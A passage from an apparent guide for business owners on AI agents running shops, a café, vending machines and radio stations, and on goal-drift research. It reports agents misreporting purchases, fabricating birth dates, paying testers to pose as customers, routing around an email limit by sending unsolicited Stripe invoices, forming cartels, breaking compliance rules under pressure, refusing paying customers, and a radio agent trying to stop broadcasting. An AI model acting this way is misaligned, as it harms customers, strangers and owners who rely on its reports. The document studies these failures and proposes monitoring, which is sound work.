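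Luna's handling of one employee shows how long such a problem can last. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before losing the job. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its policies, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision.

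The commitment is also too large for a small trial. Three years of rent come to $270,000, nearly three times the $100,000 that Luna started with, and the rent continues after the money runs out. An owner who wants to limit the loss to a known amount should start with a market stall, a vending machine or an online shop, none of which requires a long lease.

### Failures that take months to show

Andon Labs opened a second business, Andon Café in Stockholm, in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona manages two baristas through Slack. In its first week, the café took in 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068.

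Early press reports on the café differed sharply. In mid-May, the payments news site PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Three days earlier, Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, had relayed Associated Press figures showing that the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped this was a temporary effect of set-up costs.

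Later figures count against that explanation. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli report from the summer, put the café's spending in its first months at about $38,000 and its revenue at $9,000. Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пробуют себя в бизнесе* reported a similar loss of about $30,000 in two months. Even if the May figure of $16,000 was already net of sales, the café lost at least another $13,000 in the following weeks, when most of the setup should have been over. Sales were apparently falling too, since only $3,300 of the $9,000 came after the May report.

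The café also spent $8,000 more than its budget and revenue combined, which came to $30,000. The extra money must have come from somewhere else, most likely Andon Labs. Some of the later figures may include costs that the company had paid directly from the start. The amount for an owner to watch is the total paid on the business's behalf, from any account.

In the first months, Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It bought far too much and repeatedly ordered supplies the café already had. It also gave discounts to customers who asked and, according to Kommersant, agreed to consider cutting the price of an espresso from $3.50 to $1. When it noticed how little money was left, it quit restocking, and sales stopped. Andon Labs then moved it to GPT-5.5, which was more careful about costs.

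The new model made a different mistake. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* describes a visit in November, when the food display was empty. The café had been throwing away unsold pastries over the summer, so Mona stopped ordering any fresh food. The only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, office workers and families came in, asked for food and left.

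Cancelling the pastry order is easy to defend on any single day. Suppose the café buys 20 pastries at $1.50 each and sells six at $4. It pays $30, takes in $24 and loses $6, so cancelling the order saves $6 a day. But if those six customers also buy coffee that earns the café $3 each, it gives up $18 a day once they stop coming. Ordering six or seven pastries would have cut the waste and kept the customers. Some waste is still worthwhile, because at these prices an extra pastry makes money on average whenever its chance of selling is above 37.5% ($1.50 ÷ $4).

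The waste stopped at once, but the loss of customers took longer to show. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on most days in November the café had fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A two-week trial in July might have recorded the end of the waste as an improvement.

Some commitments last longer than any reasonable trial. Swedish suppliers often ask for BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that the AI agent Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall because Vattenfall did not ask for BankID. Mona did not look for the cheapest supplier. The extra cost may be small each month, but it will continue until 2029 if nobody ends the contract.

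A short trial will probably miss rare failures. If an agent has a 1% chance of a failure each day, a three-day trial has only a 3% chance of including one. Thirty days gives a 26% chance, and it takes about 300 days to reach 95%. Running 15 businesses for three days each covers 45 business-days and gives a 36% chance. This helps catch sudden failures, such as a duplicate order, but it can't reveal the effect of a decision that takes two months to drive customers away.

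### When the best result is to sell nothing

Andon Labs tried the many-businesses approach in late 2026 with a test called Make Me a Million-Bench, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to make refunds easy and had to deliver within 24 hours. They also had to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

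The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total. The averages below come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Spending is the loss plus the revenue.

| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Revenue | Average spending | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
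| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because the ranking used average profit, and Astra spent the least. A business that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15. Astra came close to doing nothing. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 on advertising for each business and would not agree to websites' terms of service. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra concluded that doing nothing was most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

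Astra's spending was too low to settle the question. If a click on an advertisement costs $2, then $65 buys about 32 clicks. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of its clicks into sales, and at that rate, 32 clicks bring no sales 58% of the time. Even a business that could work would therefore probably get no orders from $65 of advertising.

Fable's results are more useful because it sold something. Its Rescheck Desk, which prepares energy-code reports for builders, made four sales worth $316 but spent $450, a loss of $134. It spent about $113 for each $79 sale. Faisal notes that businesses run by people typically turn about 4% of clicks into sales. If Rescheck Desk had converted at 1.7% and could reach 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about nine sales and $740, for a profit of nearly $300. That makes it worth a second trial. However, four sales are too few to estimate its sales rate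 precisely, because a business that averaged anywhere between one and ten sales in 77 hours could plausibly have made four.

Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, and also the largest loss, $503. An owner who used revenue to decide where to invest would have put money into the one that lost the most. The business spent $420 to win each $169 order, and even a 4% conversion rate would barely have closed that gap.

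The ranking also reflects little of how the models behaved. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Astra asked for human help 21 times, which makes the rule against human help hard to interpret. None of this affected the scores, but it would matter to an owner who is responsible for the forms.

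Inactivity costs a business with a lease more than it costs one in a short online test. If Luna stopped buying and selling tomorrow, Andon Market would still owe $7,500 a month in rent. The online test therefore favours caution more than running the shop or the café would, and the cautious strategy that won it would slowly ruin either business.

### The bill for the model

The $2,742 does not include inference cost, which is what Andon Labs paid to run the models. Two trials by Bottleneck Labs suggest how large that cost could be.

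*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, by Bottleneck Labs, describes the first trial. One agent had 24 hours, a Mac computer and $350 to promote an existing phone app, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, revenue was zero, and the balance fell by $99.50. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447. The other $347.50 was presumably the cost of the model, which read 320.7 million tokens as it repeatedly reread its history.

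The agent spent the $99.50 on 50 paid testers and encouraged them to pay for the app, so some of the "growth" would have been its own money coming back. It also repeatedly emailed people who had tested the app, and in the final 12 hours it changed the price six times before making the app free. Bottleneck Labs blamed the approaching deadline for much of this. A business with no end date has no such deadline, so an owner may learn little from the price cuts. Paying people to look like customers is more worrying, because any agent with a monthly growth target could do the same.

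Bottleneck Labs caused some of the trial's problems itself. The bank's system for issuing cards did not work, and the company had not tested it properly. The agent also failed to notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash. Testing the equipment first, by having a person place a few small orders through the agent's accounts, would have caught the card problem for almost nothing.

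The second trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), was larger. Each of its seven agents ran on a different model and had $300, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." They earned nothing from customers. Their accounts fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a loss of about $360, or 17%. Running the models cost about $2,800 more, which brought the total loss to about $3,160, one and a half times what the agents started with.

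Divided evenly, the models cost $400 per agent, or about $133 a day. Luna's $20,000 over five months comes to about the same daily cost. At that rate, a year costs nearly $49,000, and an agent that earns 50 cents on every dollar of sales must sell about $270 of goods a day to cover its model costs. If the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test cost as much per hour as Bottleneck Labs' agents, their models added more than $6,000 to the $2,742. The real figure may be different, since the set-ups differ and prices change, but a trial that leaves out model costs can't show whether a business is profitable.

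The trial also caused trouble for strangers. The agents sent 2,797 emails. One, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses from posts by people looking for work and advertised a résumé service to them so often that one recipient started a public thread about it. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, offered audits of software projects. After its email provider limited its messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe itself emails invoices to recipients. It sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. The Grok agent sent invoices for another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled every invoice.

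None of the strangers paid the agent's invoices. If one had paid the average invoice of $247, the agent would have finished with the highest revenue of the seven. An owner who checked only the bank balance would have had no reason to look further, so a trial's results need to include outgoing messages and complaints. In this trial, the staff learned of the problem from angry replies long before the accounts could have shown it.

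Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages probably explains some of the difference between the two tests. Its agents bought advertisements, and all 12 of their sales came from those ads. Bottleneck Labs' agents were told only to make money, found selling hard, and turned to whatever channel was still open.

### Compared with a person

A loss does not prove that an agent manages badly. Many new shops with human owners lose money in their first year, and the rent at Andon Market would be $7,500 whoever ran it. A fair comparison would put a person in charge of the same shop in the same months, and nobody has done that. Without it, the remaining question is which losses a competent person would have avoided. The rent is not one of them, but the overpriced book, the days without staff and the café's empty display probably are.

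The comparison should also include the cost of running the agent. Luna's model costs $4,000 a month, which would buy about 31 hours a week of a human manager's time at $30 an hour. Luna runs 24 hours a day, but it needs people to correct it and cannot put books on a shelf. At present prices, it isn't clear that the shop has saved money by having an AI manager.

An agent's best chance of matching a person is in the vending business. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, said in June 2026, after a year of it, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His view has some support, since Anthropic's loss-making weeks had largely stopped by the end of 2025 and Observer reports that the business eventually became profitable.

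An agent could also make more profit than a person without being better at the job, because it may cost less. Suppose the machines met their target of $15,000 a quarter with a 50% margin, which leaves $2,500 a month. A person who spent ten hours a week on them at $30 an hour would cost $1,300 a month. An agent that cost $300 a month to run and needed two hours of help a week, another $260 a month, would leave a larger profit even if it sold somewhat less. But if it cost as much as Luna, it would lose money every month. The result depends on the model's bill and the hours of help, and neither Petersson nor Anthropic has published them.

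Other evidence weighs against Petersson's remark. For the simulated vending machine, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn nearly four times as much as the best agent. Just before the conference where he made the remark, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for the attendees. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent does well with a single task and gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

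The customers also make a difference, because Anthropic's employees buy branded stress balls and engraved metal cubes, work in the same building as the machine, and report its mistakes to the people who can fix them. A vending machine at a railway station has none of these advantages. Petersson's remark is plausible for a few office refrigerators with patient customers. He has been more careful about larger businesses, and told The New York Times that the Andon Market experiment shows why companies should not give AI full control.

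Petersson also has a commercial interest in the answer. Andon Labs runs the trials and offers Pion, the platform on which the 15 businesses ran. Its main customers are AI companies that want to know how well their models work on their own, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. The shops also attract attention. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company, and admits that local news coverage is helping to market it.

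The figures may still be accurate. Andon Labs published the losses of all 15 businesses on its own platform and described its agents' mistakes in detail, which a company that only wanted to sell subscriptions might have avoided. But Andon Labs can afford losses that an ordinary owner can't, because it is paying for research and publicity as well as a shop. It plans to keep Luna running for the full three years of the lease. Someone with $100,000 of savings would need to decide in advance how much they were willing to lose before stopping.

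Anyone thinking of trusting a business to such a platform could ask its operator for at least a year of one machine's bank statements, bills for the model and logs of every time a person stepped in. Andon Labs has had vending machines in offices long enough to supply these records.

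## Setting a standing goal and checking that the agent keeps to it

Andon Labs told the agent Luna to open a shop and make a profit. That goal has no final test to keep the agent to it, as the task of repairing a program would. The owner states the goal once, and then customers, suppliers and staff send the agent requests every day. These requests can slowly move its behaviour away from what the owner asked for, which researchers call goal drift.

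Drift is hard to notice because each step has a reason. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a week at $20 each and keeps 40% of the price as gross profit, or $800. A customer asks for 10% off, and the agent agrees because it costs only $2 and pleases the customer. Once every customer has learned to ask, the discounts cost $200 a week, a quarter of the gross profit, but no single discount marks the point where the agent stopped pursuing a profit. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes drift as emerging from "locally plausible actions". It warns that a check at the end of a task may come after much of the effort has been wasted; a business with no end date doesn't get even that check.

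An agent that moves a shop from candles to books because nobody buys candles has sensibly adapted to its market. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still have no standard criterion for telling such adaptation from drift. An owner can settle the question for one shop by writing down in advance what the agent may change, such as products and suppliers, and what only the owner may change, such as the lowest acceptable margin.

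### Customers who keep asking

The Andon Labs vending agent set a happy-hour price of $1 for anything, including special orders. One customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, and the agent sold him one for $1. Another asked for 1,000 credits worth $50 each, and the agent agreed to sell him the $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, which left him with nearly $49,000 to spend.

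The agent alerted Andon Labs only after someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. That estimate may be unreliable, because the agent had made arithmetic errors that day. It then cancelled happy-hour orders, so the business avoided a loss on that scale.

Developers train chat models to help whoever is writing to them. In a shop, that person is nearly always a customer. The owner, whose money is at stake, seldom joins the conversation. Andon Labs found that all its agents went to great lengths to satisfy customers and gave discounts against explicit instructions. One agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

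During the happy hour, a customer had also asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent gave itself and the customer 10 out of 10 on both while giving away the $50,000. Andon Labs judged that the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. The customer's request had given the agent a second goal, and the agent got feedback on that goal in every message, which it did not get on profit.

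### A trading desk with two goals

In the happy hour, drift is hard to separate from bad arithmetic and a poor sense of what a car costs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, isolated drift with a simulation that later studies have reused. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment firm, Apex Capital. In each step, which represents one quarter, it receives new prices and buys or sells shares. Its instructions give it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each share on offer suits only one of these goals, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

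The researchers then show the agent messages that favour the other goal. News articles describe competitors doing better, investors email to complain, and colleagues interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, it also reads articles that praise its new direction. None of the messages contains an order to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which the agent has the same goal but is under no pressure. Suppose the agent has $10 million to invest over the whole run. In the baseline, it puts $8 million into shares that suit its goal, a ratio of 0.8. Under pressure it puts in $6 million, a ratio of 0.6. The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent does better under pressure than in the baseline, the score is zero. The baseline is needed because even an agent under no pressure may leave some cash idle, which isn't drift. Arike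 and colleagues repeated this for 20 pairs of runs and averaged the scores.

All four of the 2024 models tested drifted from their goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimise emissions. The more capable models were no safer. Under the plain profit instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while their smaller counterparts scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Messages urging a change of strategy worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by arguing that the change would help pension funds. Blunt demands worked less well than this kind of appeal, which the happy-hour customers had also used.

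A stronger instruction to treat profit as the "one and only goal" and ignore emissions completely almost removed the agent's drift in this setting. The difference was statistically significant for every model and both goals.

### When a means becomes the end

A standing goal breaks down into smaller aims, such as cutting waste or collecting good reviews, and an agent can keep pursuing one of these after it no longer serves the larger goal. Arike and colleagues also tested for this. They told the agent that its real goal was to cut emissions, but that it should first maximise profits until the firm reached a certain size. The agent had to check the firm's size itself and switch to cutting emissions once the firm was large enough.

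An agent can also drift by doing nothing, so a second score measures this. It is the fraction of the portfolio still in the old, profitable shares at the end of the run, minus the same fraction in the baseline. An agent with 30% of its portfolio still in those shares, against 5% in the baseline, scores 0.25.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of chasing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost perfectly to its real goal after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. All the runs used the strong wording, so emphatic instructions were not enough for the other models. Across models, drift scores were consistently higher for failing to sell old shares than for buying new ones.

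In a shop, this kind of drift would leave old decisions in effect. The agent would stop offering new discounts but never withdraw those it had already promised, or find a better supplier but keep the standing order with the old one. An owner who reviews only new decisions would miss both problems. Andon Café's empty food display may be another case, with Mona still cutting waste when that no longer served profit. It may also have been a misjudgement. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they cannot see how much weight Mona gave to each aim.

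### An agent that copies itself

A language model produces text that fits the text before it. If the history contains a hundred messages in which the agent gave a discount, another discount fits well, regardless of the instructions at the top.

Arike and colleagues tested whether this imitation causes drift or whether the goal is too far back in a long text. They first replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless token, repeated until the text was as long as before. Nearly every model drifted much less, so distance alone explains little of the drift. Then they kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

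The researchers conclude that imitation is the main cause, but they call the second result "only suggestive" because most of its correlations with the original scores were not statistically significant. Another weakness is that an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades, which the test scores as maximum drift even though the agent has not adopted another goal. The experiment is good evidence that models copy their own history, but weaker evidence that this copying leads them to pursue the wrong goal.

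Imitation would explain why a first check can look fine. Suppose an agent gives unjustified discounts on 2% of sales in its first week, when it has no history to copy, and each later week's rate is 2% plus nine-tenths of the previous week's rate. The rate reaches 13% in the tenth week and levels off at 20%, the solution of x = 0.02 + 0.9x. An owner who approves the agent after inspecting the first week has seen only a tenth of the eventual rate.

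Andon Labs' four internet radio stations ran long enough for something like this to happen in public. Watson's *«Unerträglich»: Das passiert, wenn KI einen Radiosender übernimmt*, a German-language news report, says that in December 2025 the company gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each a station and $20 to start with, and told them to develop a show and turn a profit. The agents bought music, planned the schedule and talked between songs, but almost nobody listened for the first five months.

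Gemini sounded natural at first, then began repeating stock phrases. Watson reports that for weeks it answered 99% of comments with "Stay in the manifest!" and that it began calling listeners "biological processors". Grok gave the same weather report about every three minutes for 84 days. Claude became absorbed in trade unions and working conditions, decided that its own round-the-clock schedule was unreasonable, and tried to stop broadcasting. After reports of a fatal shooting by a US immigration officer, it turned the station into a protest channel. GPT, with the same tools and instructions, stayed unobtrusive and mostly avoided politics.

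The agents had hardly any listeners, so each had mostly its own broadcasts to react to, and imitation should be strongest under those conditions. Four stations are too few to prove this, and GPT's restraint shows that the conditions alone don't determine the outcome. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that the experiment did not support general conclusions about the models.

Listeners caused a different problem. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article that ChatGPT helped to write, relays Andon Labs' figures from early July, some weeks after the company publicised the stations. Grok accepted a payment of $1, treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned it 131 times. Callers talked Gemini into changing languages, and in one episode it broadcast a Nazi marching song before apologising. The four stations had by then earned about $5,700. The agents had the tools to buy advertising and look for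 sponsors, but they tended to spend the money quickly on more songs. They treated a bigger music library much as a goal in itself, rather than as a way to attract an audience. Andon Labs later paused the Grok station.

### A new model with an old history

Newer models do much better on the trading desk. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran the profit version with models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison, kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 quarters.

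They then let GPT-4o mini run the portfolio for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and gave the complete history to a newer model to run for another ten. The instructions were still to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which had drifted on its own, continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini also had to switch goals after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, the same failure to act that Arike and colleagues had found.

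The effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorts a queue of patients, and most models recovered completely after taking over a drifted history. Sorting a queue leaves less room for interpretation than managing a portfolio. Running a shop, with its many tools and half-finished decisions, is probably closer to managing a portfolio.

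Changing the agent's model is therefore risky for the owner. A new model that is given the full history may pick up the drift too, and good results in the developer's tests won't rule this out because those tests usually start from a clean history. The new model also has its own habits, as Mona's change of model showed at the café. It is safer to give it the original goal, the current stock and any outstanding promises, but not the old conversations.

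An owner who rewrites the goal faces the same difficulty, because the agent may keep pursuing the old one. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then changed its instructions to minimise emissions and left its history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably switched to the new goal.

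### What the instruction should contain

The strong wording that worked well on the trading desk would be dangerous in a shop because it tells the agent to ignore everything except its goal, and a shopkeeper should not ignore wage law or food safety. In Vending-Bench, where the instructions made the bank balance the only measure of success, several models formed cartels. An owner needs an instruction that is firm about the goal and equally explicit about its limits.

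Voroshilov (2026) found in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* that leaving the limits out can be harmful. The study simulated a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The law and the firm's own rules allowed the agent to write only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. Only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts met all three conditions. One version of the instructions stated these conditions in a single sentence, while the other described the agent only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting.

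A simulated manager then complained six times that too few people were getting the emails, without ever telling the agent to break a rule. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. In the worst run without the conditions, it reached 220 people. (The 2 of 15 in the paper's abstract is the result with the conditions and only three complaints.) A shop owner who writes "sales look weak, do whatever you can" is putting the same kind of pressure on an agent.

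The firm's data also influenced which condition the agent dropped. When dropping the investor requirement raised the number of possible recipients from 14 to 94, the agent dropped it and respected consent. In a version of the database where that would have added only 11 people, the agent dropped the consent requirement in all 15 runs. An agent that has behaved well in one business may therefore break a rule in another, even with the same model and instructions.

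Voroshilov tested one invented firm, scored the breaches himself and sells advice on AI governance. He ran the main experiments on a single model and had only two incomplete runs with another. The gap between 4 and 13 runs is large enough to take seriously despite these limits, but the exact rates would not apply to a real business.

Agents also drift from written limits, and from some faster than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and then 12 programming tasks, with comments in the code that gave reasons to break the rule. One rule told the agent to reuse a stored login check for speed, although checking again would be more secure. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, then broke it more and more often, and by the ninth task broke it in all ten runs. It kept to the opposite rule, which required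 security, when the comments favoured speed. Saebo and colleagues infer that agents drift towards values their training has made strong. On that reasoning, an agent will probably drift from a rule against late refunds faster than from a rule to treat customers generously, so the owner should watch the refund rule more closely.

Models differ in what they drift towards. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymising personal data, although its rule required it to, and said so in its messages to the user. Drift is not always harmful. In another test, the rule required agents to write passwords directly into the code, and those that stopped doing so were scored as having drifted, though many owners would have welcomed the change.

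### Drift, incompetence or the wrong goal

An agent that sells a car for $1 may have drifted from its goal, may not understand prices, or may be following an instruction that puts customer loyalty first. Each cause needs a different fix, and restating the goal won't help an agent that doesn't understand prices.

An owner can check whether a failure comes from the agent's instructions or its history by giving the same request to a copy that has the original instructions and no history. If the copy also fails, the owner adds the missing rule to the copy's instructions and tries again.

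| Copy with the original instructions | Copy with clearer instructions | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not needed | Drift | Restart the agent without its old history |
| Fails | Succeeds | Badly chosen or incomplete goal | Rewrite the instructions |
| Fails | Fails | Incompetence | Change the model or take the job away from it |

Each test needs several attempts, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a plain ban on price agreements stops the cartels, they belong in the second row, meaning the agents were doing what their goal rewarded. Claude's protest broadcasts are harder to place, because the instructions asked for a personality as well as a profit, and strong political opinions do give a station a personality.

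Testing the agent works better than asking it what its goal is. In the 2024 models, answers matched behaviour. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But Menon and colleagues found newer models that recognised the right goal and still left money in the wrong shares, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent is keeping to its goal.

Counting broken rules has the opposite problem, because the count includes clumsy mistakes as well as drift. Saebo and colleagues counted violations with software, then had a second model check whether the agent had openly planned to break the rule. In some runs without any pressure, the software found violations but the second model found no such plan, which suggests those agents had simply failed to carry out the instruction.

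The remedy for drift depends on what the agent has lost. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the text the agent is working from, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the agent has lost track of what it refers to. A shop agent with binding drift might remember that one supplier bills twice but apply the warning to the wrong supplier. Repeating "watch out for double billing" will not correct this, because the rule has to name the supplier.

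### Checks, and the evidence for them

The simplest check is for the harness to insert the owner's exact wording of the goal into every turn, from a file that the agent can't edit. This also protects the goal from compaction, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns can silently erase instructions. Voroshilov tested an agent that had its purpose in every turn but no limits on its database searches. It still searched too widely in 11 of 15 runs, but it never tried to write to an ineligible person. He devised this control after seeing in the same study that a stated purpose helped, so the result still needs an independent test.

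In its vending business, Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether its plans were feasible counteracted the effect of constant customer requests. It also sends its agents a daily message prompting them to reflect on their goals and actions. It has not measured how much difference either practice makes. Reminders can also lose their effect when repeated. The Claude radio agent was automatically prompted to keep broadcasting, and it increasingly rejected the prompt as patronising. The goal-switching experiments suggest that reminders help less when an agent has to undo its own earlier decisions.

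Comparing the agent with a fixed baseline catches drift that reminders have not prevented. On the first day, the owner writes a set of awkward requests, such as a plea for a discount or an offer of a bad bulk deal. Each month, software sends them to a copy of the running agent, including its history, so that the test messages stay out of the real agent's history. Suppose an agent that keeps to its goal gives in to 2% of such requests and a drifted agent gives in to 20%. If the test uses 20 requests and raises an alarm at two or more concessions, the owner gets a false alarm in about 6% of months and catches the drifted agent 93% of the time. The researchers' drift scores use the same kind of comparison, but they come from simulations with at most a few hours of reading and writing, and there is no comparable record from a real shop.

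The score should cover recent weeks. Arike and colleagues used a cumulative score for the whole run, so an agent that behaved perfectly for 20 weeks and then abandoned its goal for five would score only about 0.2. Menon and colleagues switched to scoring each quarter separately, which would give the same agent a 1.

The numbers used to check the agent also have to come from a source it can't write to, such as the till or the supplier's invoices. The happy-hour agent's scores for trust and business were highest when it was giving the most away. For a radio station, a program that counts repeated sentences would have flagged Grok's weather report on the first day, when it aired about 480 times.

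Sales and payments show drift only after it has done harm. When Voroshilov's agent was under pressure and its conditions were clearly stated, it searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs but wrote to any of them in only four. A log of searches would have given a warning in the other 11, where nothing had yet gone wrong. In a shop, the equivalent early signs are draft orders, price quotes and discounts that the agent worked out but did not offer. Reading the finished emails would not have helped, because they were correct and well written but sent to the wrong people.

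Andon Labs has other models check its vending agents' logs as they come in, in short overlapping stretches. These models are good at spotting an obviously harmful message, but the stretches are too short to reveal a slow change, so the company also has a reasoning model review much longer stretches of the history from time to time.

A log changes nothing by itself, and Voroshilov measured no effect from his. Two controls on the tools stopped emails to ineligible people outright. One limited the contact search to eligible people, and the other checked each recipient before sending. With only the log and the check before sending in place, the agent tried to write to ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, and the software refused every attempt. But an agent that doesn't know its limits wastes time and its owner's inference budget on refused attempts. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared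 with 19 to 25 when all the controls were on, and two of them ended without the agent emailing anyone.

When a check finds drift, the experiments suggest that restarting the agent works better than arguing with it. The newer models on the trading desk kept to their goal when they started with a clean history, but several lost it when they inherited a history that already showed drift. However, a restart also wipes the agent's memory of any promises to customers that are not in its records.

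## Keeping records the agent can rely on

An agent can lose any promise it hasn't recorded when its owner restarts it, when a session ends, or when the harness compacts the history. An agent that runs a shop for a year goes through hundreds of session ends and compactions.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose three things happen on Monday at a candle shop. A supplier emails that 40 candles will ship on Thursday. The agent promises a customer to hold two blue candles until Saturday. The owner writes on Slack, "Don't order from Northlight until I've checked their last invoice." For now, the agent's context window contains all three messages word for word.

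By the afternoon the window is nearly full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually compact the history at 90% to 95% of the window. The model's summary, which replaces the history, might read: "Candles reordered, 40 arriving Thursday. Next: price the greeting cards." This is a fair account of where the work stands, but it changes "ship on Thursday" to "arriving Thursday" and omits both the promise and the owner's instruction.

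In the evening the agent writes its notes to a file, working from the summary, so the notes cannot include the promise either. On Tuesday the harness starts a new session and either puts the notes into the context window or only tells the agent where the file is, in which case the agent may never open it.

On Friday morning the agent reads that the candles were due on Thursday, finds none in stock and orders 40 more, possibly from Northlight. On Saturday the customer learns that somebody else has bought her candles. The owner will notice the double order when the boxes arrive, and the customer will complain, but an order from Northlight would look like any other. To notice it, someone would have to compare the week's purchases with an instruction that now exists only in Slack.

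The more times an agent rewrites its notes, the more likely it is to lose a given item. If each rewrite keeps the item 95% of the time, the item is more likely than not to be gone after 14 rewrites.

### Mona's eggs and napkins

In its first weeks at a tiny café, the AI agent Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), also lists 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes and 120 eggs, though the café had no stove.

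Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told the Associated Press that the likely cause was the model's limited context window. She said that once old orders drop out of the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

That would explain repeat orders of things the café already had. It does not explain the eggs, because Mona could not have learned from a record of past orders that the café had no stove. Mona bought the tomatoes to replace fresh ones that kept spoiling, which was a bad idea rather than a lapse of memory. Missing the bakeries' deadline was a failure of timing.

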